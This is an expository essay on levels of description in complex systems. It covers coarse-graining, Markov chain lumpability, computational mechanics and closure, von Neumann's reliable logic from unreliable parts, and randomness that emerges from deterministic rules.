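# Levels of description in complex systems: when a coarse pattern is enough and when only the fine-grained computation explains behaviour

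## Levels of description and how one is obtained from another

A level of description is a way of specifying a system with a particular vocabulary and amount of detail. A forecaster describes the air over a city by its pressure, temperature and humidity. A physicist could in principle describe the same air by listing the position and velocity of every molecule. The forecaster's few numbers leave out almost all of this detail but still allow a useful forecast. Most of science uses descriptions that leave things out, so philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have all asked why this works and in which systems it does not.

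### One addition, described three times

Suppose a computer runs the line c = a + b when a is 2 and b is 3, so that c becomes 5. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how such a step runs on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. The processor reads an instruction to add the contents of one register (a small store for a number) to the contents of another. Decoding the instruction switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the two numbers and stores the output. A programmer needs only this description in terms of numbers, registers and instructions.

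The arithmetic unit contains a row of one-bit adders, each made of a few logic gates. A logic gate is a circuit whose output is a fixed function of its inputs. At this level the numbers are strings of binary digits. Written with three digits, 2 is 010 and 3 is 011. The adder for the rightmost digits receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. The next adder receives 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The third adder receives two 0s and the carry, and outputs 1. The result is 101, which is 5 in binary.

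Each gate in turn consists of a few transistors, and the whole chip has 3,510 of them. At this level there are only moving charge and changing voltages on wires, with no digits.

The starting voltages and the known behaviour of transistors fix the final voltages, but this account in terms of charge does not include the number 5, the value of c. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, work through a similar case, a machine that adds 01 and 10 to get 11, and stress that its designers chose to read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Someone has to encode the numbers as voltages, let the hardware run and decode the voltages at the end. With another decoding, the same physical run can count as another computation. If one reads high as 0 and low as 1 throughout, the three-digit example above starts from 5 and 4 and ends at 2, and the circuit computes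 a + b + 1 instead of a + b, dropping any digit beyond the third. The physical process must also match the arithmetic reliably under the chosen reading, and *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes the work of securing that match as debugging.

The level of description needed depends on what one wants to explain. The variable c is 5 and not 6 because a held 2, b held 3 and the instruction was to add, and this explanation holds for any working machine. If a transistor had failed and c had come out as 4, the program would not explain the error. One would have to examine the gates, and perhaps the voltages, to find the fault.

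### States and partitions

A micro-state is a full specification of a system at the finer level. A macro-state is a class of micro-states that the coarser description treats as the same. For gas in a sealed jar, the micro-state gives the position and velocity of every molecule, and a macro-state contains all the arrangements with a given temperature and pressure. Coarse-graining is the many-to-one map from micro-states to macro-states. It partitions the micro-states, so each belongs to exactly one macro-state. "Micro" and "macro" are relative terms, since a binary digit is a macro-state of some voltages and part of the micro-state of a number.

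A coarse-graining can discard more information about some states than others. For example, two registers of three binary digits each have 64 joint states. A description that records only the sum of the two numbers sorts these states into 15 classes, one for each sum from 0 to 14. The class "sum is 5" has six members (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and the same pairs reversed), while "sum is 0" has only one. The sum is therefore enough to recover the two numbers when it is 0, but not when it is 5.

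Philosophers speak of multiple realisation when many different micro-states belong to one macro-state. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that multiple realisation in this sense needs no separate argument, because it is what grouping states together means. They distinguish it from the much stronger claim that a function can run in any material. Philosophers also use the term when things made of different materials share a property. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, repeats the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a payment, which can be made by handing over a stack of dollar bills or by moving electrons. Some properties are lost when the material changes. Chandaria and colleagues note that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, whereas a simulated calculator really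 does add.

Supervenience, the converse constraint, means that two systems cannot differ at the macro level without also differing at the micro level. Two jars of gas in exactly the same molecular state must have the same temperature, though two jars at the same temperature will almost certainly differ in molecular state. Supervenience holds wherever a coarse-graining map exists, because the map assigns only one macro-state to each micro-state. It can be hard to decide how much of the world the micro-state has to cover. Potochnik observes that a fish's camouflage depends on the fish, its surroundings and its predators, so a complete description of the fish alone would not determine whether it is camouflaged.

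List (2022) argues in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* that a macro-level statement may have no translation into micro-level terms, even if the micro-state fixes the macro-state. If there are infinitely many possible micro-level worlds, then the sets of such worlds are uncountable, meaning that even an endless list could not include them all. A language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. Almost all sets of micro-level worlds therefore have no sentence that picks them out, and the set that corresponds to a given macro-level statement may be one of these. The argument shows only that a translation is not guaranteed. The sets that interest scientists are hardly a random selection, and some have well-known translations. For example, the temperature of a dilute gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

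### Size, task and resolution

People use the word "level" for at least three different orderings, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One way to order levels is by size and composition. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam set out a famous version, with elementary particles at the bottom, then atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Things at each level are the parts of things at the next. But composition does not always settle a thing's level. List cites Jaegwon Kim's remark that a slab of marble is not a higher-level thing than the smaller pieces of marble that make it up. A computer has both electrical and computational properties, and composition gives no reason to assign it to the electrical level rather than the computational one.

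The neuroscientist David Marr used "levels" in a different sense, to distinguish the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. He called the task the "computational" level, which is a confusing name when the system is a computer. His example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes briefly. The task is addition, with its rules about zero, order and grouping. The algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The hardware is wires and transistors. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, including one that specifies which mechanisms carry out the algorithm but not what those mechanisms are made of.

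The remaining ordering is by resolution. One description is higher than another if it groups together states that the other keeps apart. Chandaria and colleagues recast Marr's scheme in these terms. All the machines that run one algorithm form a class, which can include both a laptop and a person with index cards. All the algorithms that compute one function form a larger class, so two quite different methods of sorting a list count as the same at the level of the task. This scheme hides a difference between a physical property like temperature and an algorithm. A gas has a temperature at an instant, but which algorithm a machine is running depends on how its states follow one another and on what would have happened with other inputs, so one snapshot of its voltages isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

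From here on, "level" on its own refers to resolution. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, note that purely descriptive levels are easy to define, since any arbitrary choice of details to leave out produces one. Dropping a decimal place from every measurement, for example, gives a coarser description but no new insight. A coarser description is useful only if it has some further property, such as a regularity that can be stated in its terms.

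### Whether nature itself has levels

Potochnik doubts that the world is divided into neat levels, mainly because the relations people use to sort things into levels give conflicting results. A sodium ion may be part of an elephant or part of a salt solution, so composition gives it no fixed rank. Size doesn't reliably track speed either. The solder in a single joint of an old water pipe creeps very slowly, but the failure of the whole water system that eventually results is sudden. She adds that abstractness is a property of descriptions, because one can describe a thing of any size in more or less detail.

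In her chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, she raises a different objection, which seems more damaging to attempts to arrange explanations in layers. Scientists' explanations of one phenomenon are seldom coarser and finer versions of each other. To explain a tendency to aggression, for example, neuroscientists cite neural pathways, geneticists cite genes and sociologists cite social surroundings. These are separate influences, so coarse-graining a description of the genes does not yield a description of the social surroundings.

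List agrees with the critics about levels of things, but replies that levels belong primarily to descriptions. Each level is a system of concepts that draws some distinctions and ignores others. Levels in this sense need not fall into a single order, since biology and geology may both be coarser than physics without either being coarser than the other. List also argues that levels exist in reality as well as in our descriptions. He holds that each descriptive language picks out a corresponding set of facts, and that it would be a kind of miracle if science succeeded so well with levelled descriptions while nothing in reality corresponded to them. The philosopher John Heil, whom List cites as a critic, objects that this means inferring features of the world from the way we talk.

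The chip example gives List's view some support. Descriptions in terms of gates work because engineers designed the circuits to settle at clearly high or clearly low voltages, so the success of that partition depends on the hardware and not on anyone's taste. It is less clear whether the gates should also be called a layer of reality, but this matters little as long as one is partitioning the states of a single system. Because of Potochnik's point about aggression, though, one has to check that two descriptions describe the same states before comparing them as coarse and fine.

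### Rules, chance and Markov chains

To make predictions, one needs both a partition and a rule for how states follow one another. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) take a theory to consist of a space of states and an evolution rule, and the coarse theory has its own space and rule. A deterministic rule gives exactly one next state for each present state, as the 6502 does for a given input. In a random process, such as the throw of a die, several next states are possible, each with a probability. List holds that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level of description, so the same system can be deterministic under a fine description and random under a coarse one.

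A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In a simple board game with dice, for example, the chance of reaching square 40 on the next throw depends on the square the piece occupies now, however it got there. A table can describe the whole process, with a row for each present state and a column for each possible next state. The probabilities in each row add up to 1. A deterministic rule is the special case in which every row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

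Whether a process is a Markov chain depends on what one counts as its state. Drawing cards from a pack without putting them back is Markov if the state is the set of cards left, but not if it is only the last card drawn, because earlier draws still matter. Carroll and Parola apply the same reasoning to people, whose behaviour seems to depend on their past but no longer depends on history once their memories are included in the present state. Coarse-graining instead removes information from the state, which can make prediction worse. A coarse description avoids this, and is called closed, if its own present and past predict its future as well as the micro-state would.

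A large language model combines a deterministic calculation with a random draw. The model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations using numbers called weights, which are set in training and stay fixed during use. Software splits the input text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network combines these lists with the weights and with each other. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. At the end, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then samples (randomly draws) one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Apart from small numerical variations in the hardware, the same text yields the same probabilities, so chance enters only at the draw, and software that always takes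 the most probable token removes it. With fixed settings, the process is a Markov chain if the state is all the text the model can take in at once, but generally not if the state is only the last token.

### Predicting and explaining

Suppose a language model completes "2 + 3 =" with "5" and answers thousands of other sums correctly. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict its next answer without knowing whether the network carries digits, retrieves stored answers or uses some unfamiliar method.

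Even the finest level of description can predict behaviour without explaining it. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of the 6502 and a simulation good enough to run video games, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of state information per second. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but this does not mean they were specific to that game. They implement simple functions such as adding, which one game needed and another did not. The simulation predicted every voltage, but the analyses did not recover the registers and adders that electrical engineering students learn about.

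Whether a coarse description predicts well is therefore a separate question from whether it explains, and the two require different evidence. We can test its predictions by comparing them with those available from the finer description. Testing whether it explains requires finding out what the outcome depended on, usually by asking what would have happened with another value in *a*, another instruction, or a broken gate.

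## When a coarse description can predict by itself

The simplest way to test whether a coarse description is closed is to work out the next macro-state by two routes and compare the results. One route runs the fine rule on the micro-state and coarse-grains the outcome. The other coarse-grains the micro-state at the start and then runs a coarse rule on the macro-state. Let *f* be the coarse-graining map, *T* the fine rule and *S* the coarse rule. The description passes if some rule *S* satisfies

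*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*x*)) for every micro-state *x*.

One example is a counter that adds 1 at each tick and returns to 0 after 9. A coarse description that records only whether the digit is odd or even is enough to predict whether the next digit will be odd or even, because the two alternate at every tick. Recording only whether the digit is below 5 is not enough to predict whether the next digit will be below 5, because 3 and 4 are both below 5, but 3 moves to 4 and 4 moves to 5.

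The equation fails whenever two micro-states in the same class move to different classes. For a random process, the condition is that all the micro-states in a class have the same total probability of moving to each of the other classes.

A coarse description can predict its own future without being useful. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate* that if we put every micro-state into a single class, the prediction that the system will stay in that class is always correct but uninformative. Atmanspacher (2016), in *On Macrostates in Complex Multi-Scale Systems*, likewise distinguishes whether a partition stays stable as the micro-states change from whether the resulting macro-states are meaningful.

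### A three-state example

The following Markov chain has three states.

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

State 1 forms group A, and states 2 and 3 form group B. The chance of going from B to A is 0.3 whether the system is in state 2 or state 3. The system is more likely to stay in state 3 than in state 2, but that difference affects only moves within B. The groups therefore form a Markov chain of their own, which makes the original chain lumpable. In the grouped chain, the system stays in A or moves to B with probability 0.5 each, and it returns from B to A with probability 0.3.

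If the last row is changed to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), state 3 leads back to A with probability 0.1, while state 2 still does so with probability 0.3. The chance of leaving B then depends on which state the system occupies. When the system has just entered B from A, the two states are equally likely, so the chance of leaving is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

The system stays in B with probability 0.8, made up of 0.3 for ending in state 2 and 0.5 for ending in state 3. If it stays, it is now in state 2 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the chance of leaving at the next step is 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.175. If it stays again, that chance drops to about 0.161, and it keeps falling towards 0.144. An observer who sees only the letters would find that the longer the system has been in B, the less likely it is to leave, so the current letter alone is no longer enough for the best forecast.

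### Remembering the past

A coarse description's past can sometimes supply information that its present state lacks. Suppose a traffic light shows red for two seconds and then green for two seconds. A driver who sees only that the light is red can't tell what colour it will be one second later, but a driver who also knows it was green a second ago can tell that it will still be red. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent cycle of four states to show that a description can be closed without being lumpable. The definition of closure therefore includes a description's past as well as its present, whereas the equation above uses only the present. Memory helps much less in the altered three-state chain, where the time since the last A slightly improves a guess about whether the system is in state 2 or state 3 but never settles it.

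Most of the past is usually not worth remembering. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, gives a rule for what to keep. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

past *h* and past *h′* are equivalent if P(future | *h*) = P(future | *h′*) for all futures.

All pasts of a fair coin belong to one causal state, since none of them helps to predict the next toss. The traffic light has four causal states. Predicting the next position of a particle moving at constant velocity requires its last two positions. Its causal state amounts to its position and velocity, and anything earlier is redundant. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps everything useful for prediction. They also form a Markov chain, even if the observations do not.

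In the altered three-state chain, A contains only state 1, so once A appears, the earlier letters no longer help predict what comes next. The causal states of the letter sequence are therefore "A now", "B for one step", "B for two steps" and so on without end, each with its own probability that the next letter will be different. Merging two of the three states produces a process whose best description needs infinitely many states, so a coarse description can be more complicated than the fine one it came from.

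An ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of the causal states together with the probabilities of moving between them and producing each observation. One of two ways to read it is as a random process that generates the data, with states hidden from an observer who sees only the letters it produces. In the state "B for one step", for instance, it produces the letter A with probability 0.2 and moves to "A now", or produces B with probability 0.8 and moves to "B for two steps".

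In the other reading, the letters are inputs and the ε-machine is an automaton, like the controller of a lift or a vending machine. An A sends it to "A now", and a B sends it one place further along the list. The present state and the next letter together determine the next state, so nothing in this version is random. Both readings describe the same mathematical object, so Rosas and colleagues can connect questions about what drives a system with questions about what it computes.

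### What makes a good macro-state

Physicists have long disagreed about whether macro-states are facts about matter or reflections of our ignorance. Shalizi and Moore find both extremes hard to accept. If entropy only measured ignorance, they say, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough of it. But if macro-states were purely objective, there should be one correct level of description, and physicists successfully describe the same fluid either by its overall temperature or by its density at each point.

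In their answer, people choose which quantities to observe and predict, and the dynamics of the system then determine the causal states of those observations, regardless of anyone's preferences. If the causal states differ from the original observations, one should revise the observations until they match. Observations that need no further revision are good macro-states.

For an ideal gas near equilibrium, knowing the past pressure, volume and temperature does not improve predictions made from their present values. In other systems, the first choice of variables is too coarse. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but this dependence on history disappears once the description includes the iron's present magnetisation.

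The first choice of variables can also be too fine. In some liquid crystals the rod-shaped molecules have no distinguishable head and tail, so a description can treat opposite directions as the same. The interval between observations matters too. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one year's values don't help predict the next year's. All pasts then belong to a single causal state, even though the same variables would predict well over shorter times.

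Shalizi and Moore then say that one level emerges from another if its variables are a coarse-graining of the other level's variables and are more efficient to predict. Specifying the present causal state takes a certain amount of information, measured in bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers). Efficiency is the fraction of this information that bears on the future.

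One example is a cubic centimetre of argon with its temperature, pressure and number of atoms fixed, so that only its internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over one millisecond, 4.4 bits of uncertainty arise, which leaves 28.9 bits useful for prediction, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the state of every atom takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which about half are still useful after one nanosecond, an efficiency of 0.5.

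The two figures use very different time steps, and Shalizi and Moore note that this favours the atoms. The efficiency for the energy would be close to 1 over a nanosecond, and the efficiency for the atoms would be close to 0 over a millisecond. The comparison supports their claim about argon, but it also shows that a level's efficiency depends on the time step.

A closed level need not be emergent in this sense. In the lumpable three-state chain, the groups A and B predict their own future as well as anything could, but less efficiently than the three original states, a situation Crutchfield calls "submergence". At the coarse level, about 0.03 of the 0.95 bits in the present state help predict the future, an efficiency of 3 per cent. At the fine level, the figures are 0.15 out of 1.57 bits, or 9 per cent.

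### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use computational mechanics to ask when a natural system has something like software. They too start from the program line c = a + b, and distinguish three ways a coarse process might be self-contained.

Informational closure is closure in the sense used so far, written as an equation:

I(coarse past; coarse future) = I(fine past; coarse future).

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lumpable chain satisfies this equation, but the altered chain does not.

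Rosas and colleagues define causal closure using a second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups fine pasts by the *coarse* futures they predict. A coarse process is causally closed if the υ-machine's states correspond one-to-one with the causal states obtained from coarse observations alone. For the altered chain, the υ-machine keeps states 2 and 3 separate because they lead back to A with different probabilities, and an observer who sees only the letters cannot recover that distinction. For the lumpable chain, it merges them, leaving just A and B.

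Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had earlier compared four ways of defining a closed level precisely, and Rosas and colleagues credit them with a more restricted version of the equivalence. The result is less surprising given that Rosas and colleagues define a cause in terms of prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle does not cause one. Rosas and colleagues accept that their causal states show what an intervention would do only if the fine description leaves out nothing relevant, and that they are otherwise a best guess.

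Some researchers also object to treating the coarse level as a cause. In Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, the complex-systems researcher Chris Adami welcomes the attempt to make emergence mathematical but is uncomfortable with the idea that the macro scale drives the micro scale, since people invented the macro variables. The theorem does not depend on this idea, because it concerns how much one must know about a system to predict its coarse future.

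Computational closure holds when some grouping of the fine ε-machine's states gives the ε-machine of the coarse process. A scientist who already has the fine theory can then simplify it to get the coarse theory, without starting again from coarse data. The altered three-state chain is not computationally closed, because its fine ε-machine has three states and its coarse ε-machine has infinitely many, which no grouping of three states can produce.

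A further theorem shows that causal closure guarantees computational closure if the macro-state depends only on the present micro-state. The converse is false. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state counterexample that amounts to a device with a screen that shows one letter, A or B, while the next letter stays hidden. At each step the hidden letter moves to the screen and a fair coin toss selects a new hidden letter. Someone who watches only the screen sees a sequence of fair coin tosses, which has a single causal state. Merging all the states of any machine gives a single state, so the displayed sequence is computationally closed. But anyone who could look inside the device would know the next letter for certain, so the sequence is not causally closed.

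The displayed letters in this device form a Markov chain only for suitable starting conditions. If someone sets the hidden letter to A and lets the coin determine the rest, the first change of the screen is no longer random. Mathematicians call a chain weakly lumpable if its groups form a Markov chain for at least one set of starting probabilities, and strongly lumpable if they do for every set. Here, "lumpable" alone means strongly lumpable. Rosas and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, strong lumpability of the fine causal states produces informationally and causally closed levels. Weak lumpability guarantees only computational closure, which even a small change in the probabilities of the states can destroy. Their result is also useful in practice, because algorithms already exist that search Markov chains for lumpable groupings.

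### Several closed levels in one system

*Software in the natural world* uses the Ehrenfest model, a standard model of how a gas spreads between two connected chambers, as a case study. At each step, one of *n* molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. The micro-state specifies the chamber of every molecule, and the macro-state is the number of molecules in the left chamber. Rosas and colleagues use 40 molecules in a simulation, which gives over a trillion micro-states but only 41 macro-states.

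If the left chamber contains *z* molecules, the chance of picking one of them is *z*/*n*. The count therefore falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n* and stays the same with probability 1 − *q*. With 30 of 40 molecules on the left and *q* = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the count tends to drift back towards 20. Every arrangement with the same count has the same three probabilities, whatever the starting conditions, so the model is strongly lumpable.

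One can simulate the count exactly with 41 states and ignore the individual molecules. Similarly, someone who wants to influence future counts can set the present count and gains nothing by also choosing where each molecule goes. Rosas and colleagues also show how to divide up the information the system carries from one step to the next. For four molecules with *q* = 0.5, their formula gives 2 bits for the whole system in the long run. The count carries about 0.64 of these bits, and the remaining 1.36 concern which molecules are where.

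The molecules in the Ehrenfest model do not influence each other, but a coarse description can also be closed when the parts of a system do. One example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which neurons switch each other on and off, and the strengths of their connections store several patterns. Rosas and colleagues show that each neuron's total input depends only on how similar the network's present activity is to each stored pattern. A network with five stored patterns therefore has a closed description consisting of five similarity scores, however many neurons it contains. This result follows from the formula that sets the connections in a Hopfield network, which a real brain need not obey.

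A system can have more than one closed level above the micro-state. Rosas and colleagues imagine a walker that moves at random around a network of tightly knit communities with weak links between them. All links within communities have one strength, and all links between communities have another. The sequence of communities the walker visits is closed, because the exact node has no effect on which community comes next. The sequence of community *sizes* is also closed. To predict whether the walker will be in a community of 10 nodes or one of 20, it is therefore enough to know the sizes of the communities it has visited.

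These levels form part of a lattice, an ordering in which any two descriptions have a single closest description above both and a single closest one below both. Listing every possible coarse-graining is impractical for all but tiny systems, because there are 52 ways to group five states and 115,975 ways to group ten. Keeping only the causally closed ones shortens the list but leaves some odd entries. A part of a system that is pure noise counts as closed, since nothing at any level could help to predict it, and two exact copies of one process count as separate levels.

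Rosas and colleagues deal with both cases by comparing ε-machines instead of the groupings themselves. Pure noise has an ε-machine with one state, as does the useless description that puts everything into a single class. Two copies of a process share one ε-machine, so they count as one computation. Rosas and colleagues propose the lattice of these machines as a map of which computations a system carries out at which level.

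Researchers still dispute whether such a map captures emergence. *Software in the natural world* uses the word for self-contained levels, while many writers use it to mean that something new appears at the higher level. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, restates the three closures and finds it unclear how they relate to novelty. The Ehrenfest count, for example, is a perfectly closed level at which nothing especially new happens. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats causal states as a special case of a broader mathematical framework and sets further conditions for a step up in level to count as emergence. Closure is more defensible as a criterion for when one can safely ignore detail.

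### When closure is only approximate

A more serious objection is that exact closure hardly ever occurs. Rosas and colleagues themselves call lumpability "the exception and not the rule". In a three-state chain, grouping states 2 and 3 works only if their chances of leading to state 1 are exactly equal. Probabilities chosen at random would almost never meet this condition, and no measurement is precise enough to confirm it. The Ehrenfest model has exact closure only because its molecules are all alike. If one molecule moved between the chambers slightly more readily than the others, the count alone would no longer be enough.

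Closure is rarely exact outside idealised models, but a forecaster can usually accept a small error. The original test provides one way to measure that error. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) defines closure error as the discrepancy between evolving a system and then coarse-graining it, and coarse-graining it and then evolving the result. In the altered three-state chain, the long-run chance of leaving B averages 0.16. A coarse rule that always uses this number is wrong by 0.14 when the system is in state 2 and by 0.06 when it is in state 3.

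Another measure, from information theory, is the extra uncertainty, in bits, that comes from not knowing the micro-state. For the altered chain, someone who knows only the present letter has on average 0.723 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the entire history of letters reduces this to 0.721 bits, and knowing the micro-state reduces it to 0.691. The closure error is therefore about 0.03 bits per step. Rosas and colleagues describe a four-state chain with a much larger gap, where the best coarse forecast leaves 0.733 bits of uncertainty and knowing the micro-state leaves 0.552. For the device with the hidden letter, the gap is one bit, the maximum for two letters.

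Which measure to use depends on the purpose. The system is three times as likely to leave B from state 2 as from state 3, yet the error is only 0.03 bits. Someone who needs only the long-run share of time spent in B can ignore this difference, but it may matter to someone who has to act on the next step. Small errors at each step can also add up over a long forecast, so the one-step error does not show how far ahead a coarse rule will work.

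Averages are especially misleading when the exceptions are rare and severe. Quanta Magazine gives the example of the heart, which pumps regardless of differences in gene activity and protein concentrations between its muscle cells, because the cells still work in much the same way. Many genetic mutations make no difference to health, but changing a single letter of DNA can be catastrophic. Rosas calls this partial independence from small details "leaky" emergence and wonders whether living things benefit from it, since large-scale behaviour sometimes needs to respond to those details. A description of the heart as a pump could therefore have a tiny average error and still fail completely for a particular patient.

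Measuring closure error in a real system is also harder than in these examples. The case studies in *Software in the natural world* are all models whose rules are fully known, whereas an experimenter has only data. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems is the difficulty of estimating large ε-machines. Algorithms can find nearly lumpable groupings in noisy data, but the user must first decide how large an error to accept.

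## Deterministic at one level, random or quantum at another

Changing the level of description can also change whether a system looks random. A laptop gets 5 every time it adds 2 and 3, although the voltages on its wires fluctuate unpredictably. A tumbling die follows the laws of mechanics, but a gambler who sees only the faces can't predict the result with better than a one-in-six chance. A system is deterministic if its present state allows only one next state, so whether it is deterministic depends on what counts as a state.

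### Reliable logic from unreliable parts

The voltage on a wire in a chip is never exactly at its intended value, because heat jostles the electrons and neighbouring wires disturb each other. Logic gates restore the signal, so this noise doesn't build up from gate to gate. In TTL, a family of chips that became common in the 1960s, any input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and any input above 2 volts counts as 1. A gate's output has to meet tighter limits, below 0.4 volts for 0 and above 2.4 volts for 1. If a 0 leaves one gate at 0.3 volts and picks up 0.3 volts of noise on its way to the next, it arrives at 0.6 volts and still counts as 0. The next gate's output is again within the tighter limits.

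This works because a gate's output hardly changes with its input, except in a narrow range between the two bands. The gate discards the exact voltage and, with it, most of the noise. A programmer can then treat the digits as if they followed exact rules.

Restoration fails if a disturbance pushes a voltage into the wrong band, or if a part breaks. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), lectures published in 1956. He assumed that every component gives the wrong output with a small, fixed probability. Without protection, these errors accumulate. If a memory stores one binary digit and has a 1 per cent chance of flipping it at each cycle, his formula gives a probability of only 0.57 that the digit is correct after 100 cycles.

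The simplest protection is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with probability *p*, the vote goes wrong when exactly two copies err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or when all three do, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so voting makes errors more than 30 times rarer.

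That calculation assumes a perfect voter. If the voter gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). With ε and *p* both 0.01, the error is 0.0103, slightly worse than a single copy. Voting still helps over a long computation, because repeated votes hold the error near 0.0103, whereas an unprotected memory drifts towards a random guess.

Even repeated voting fails if the voter's error rate, ε, is more than one in six. Suppose each copy is right with probability ½ + *d*, where *d* is small. A perfect vote increases this margin to about 1.5*d*, and an unreliable voter then shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The margin grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be less than 1/6. To protect an arbitrary circuit this way, von Neumann needed components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and the number of components roughly tripled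 with each further step between input and output. For a calculation 160 steps deep, he calculated that the number of components would grow by a factor of about 2 × 10⁷⁶, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

His more practical scheme replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle carries a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are live and a 0 if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The value of a bundle is a macro-state because it doesn't depend on which wires are wrong.

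Logical operations on bundles tend to increase the share of wrong wires. Suppose a device takes a majority vote, wire by wire, across three bundles of five. If two bundles have four live wires each and the third has none, the output may have only three live wires, because the faults in the two good bundles can be in different positions. A restoring stage therefore follows each operation. Each voter in this stage takes the majority of three wires brought together by a random shuffle. If a fraction α of the wires is live before this stage, about 3α² − 2α³ are live after it, by the same formula as for three copies. With perfect voters, repeating the stage reduces the share of wrong wires from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, then 3 per cent, then 0.3 per cent. Von Neumann compared this stage to amplification in electrical circuits.

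For components that fail once in 200 operations, he estimated that bundles of 1,000 wires would malfunction about 3 times in 100, and bundles of 10,000 less than once in a billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. The deterministic description of such a machine is an approximation, and its designer can reduce the error by using larger bundles.

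All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If a power fault makes all three copies fail together once in 1,000 runs, the vote is wrong at least that often, whatever the formula gives. Von Neumann shuffled the wires to keep their errors independent. He also conceded that it was unrealistic to assume every component had the same constant probability of failure, unaffected by its history.

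Large objects can also behave predictably without any voting. A baseball's flight is predictable because the random behaviour of its particles averages out (Musser 2015, *Is the Cosmos Random?*). Errors in a stored digit do not average out this way. Information held anywhere during a computation is subject to decay, so something has to maintain it actively (Gács 1986).

### A fair coin made from an exact rule

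Randomness can also appear at the coarse level when the fine level has none. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, this rule gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, 0.872 and 0.448. A coarse record shows only whether each number is below one half (A) or above it (B). For these nine numbers, including the initial 0.3, the record is ABBBAAABA.

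For typical starting points, such a record has the statistics of a fair coin. A and B each appear half the time, each possible pair of letters appears a quarter of the time, and so on for longer sequences. The reason is easier to see after substituting *x* = sin²(π*s*/2), where *s* also runs from 0 to 1. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²2θ, the rule now doubles *s* if it is at most one half, and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2*s*. The letters stay the same, because *x* is below one half exactly when *s* is. List and Pivato (2015) use this simpler rule as their main example in *Emergent Chance*.

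If *s* starts between 0 and ¼, the record begins AA, and if it starts between ¼ and ½, the record begins AB. The next two quarters give BB and BA. Sequences of *t* letters divide the range into 2ᵗ equal pieces, so every sequence of a given length has the same share of starting points. The earlier letters don't help to predict the next one. They narrow down where *s* started, but each step doubles the width of the remaining interval, so the present value of *s* could be anywhere in the half that the latest letter indicates.

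Some starting points are not typical. If *x* starts at 0 or ¾, it never moves, and if *s* starts at a fraction such as 1/7, the record eventually repeats. There are infinitely many such exceptions, but their total length is zero, so a starting point chosen at random will almost certainly not be one.

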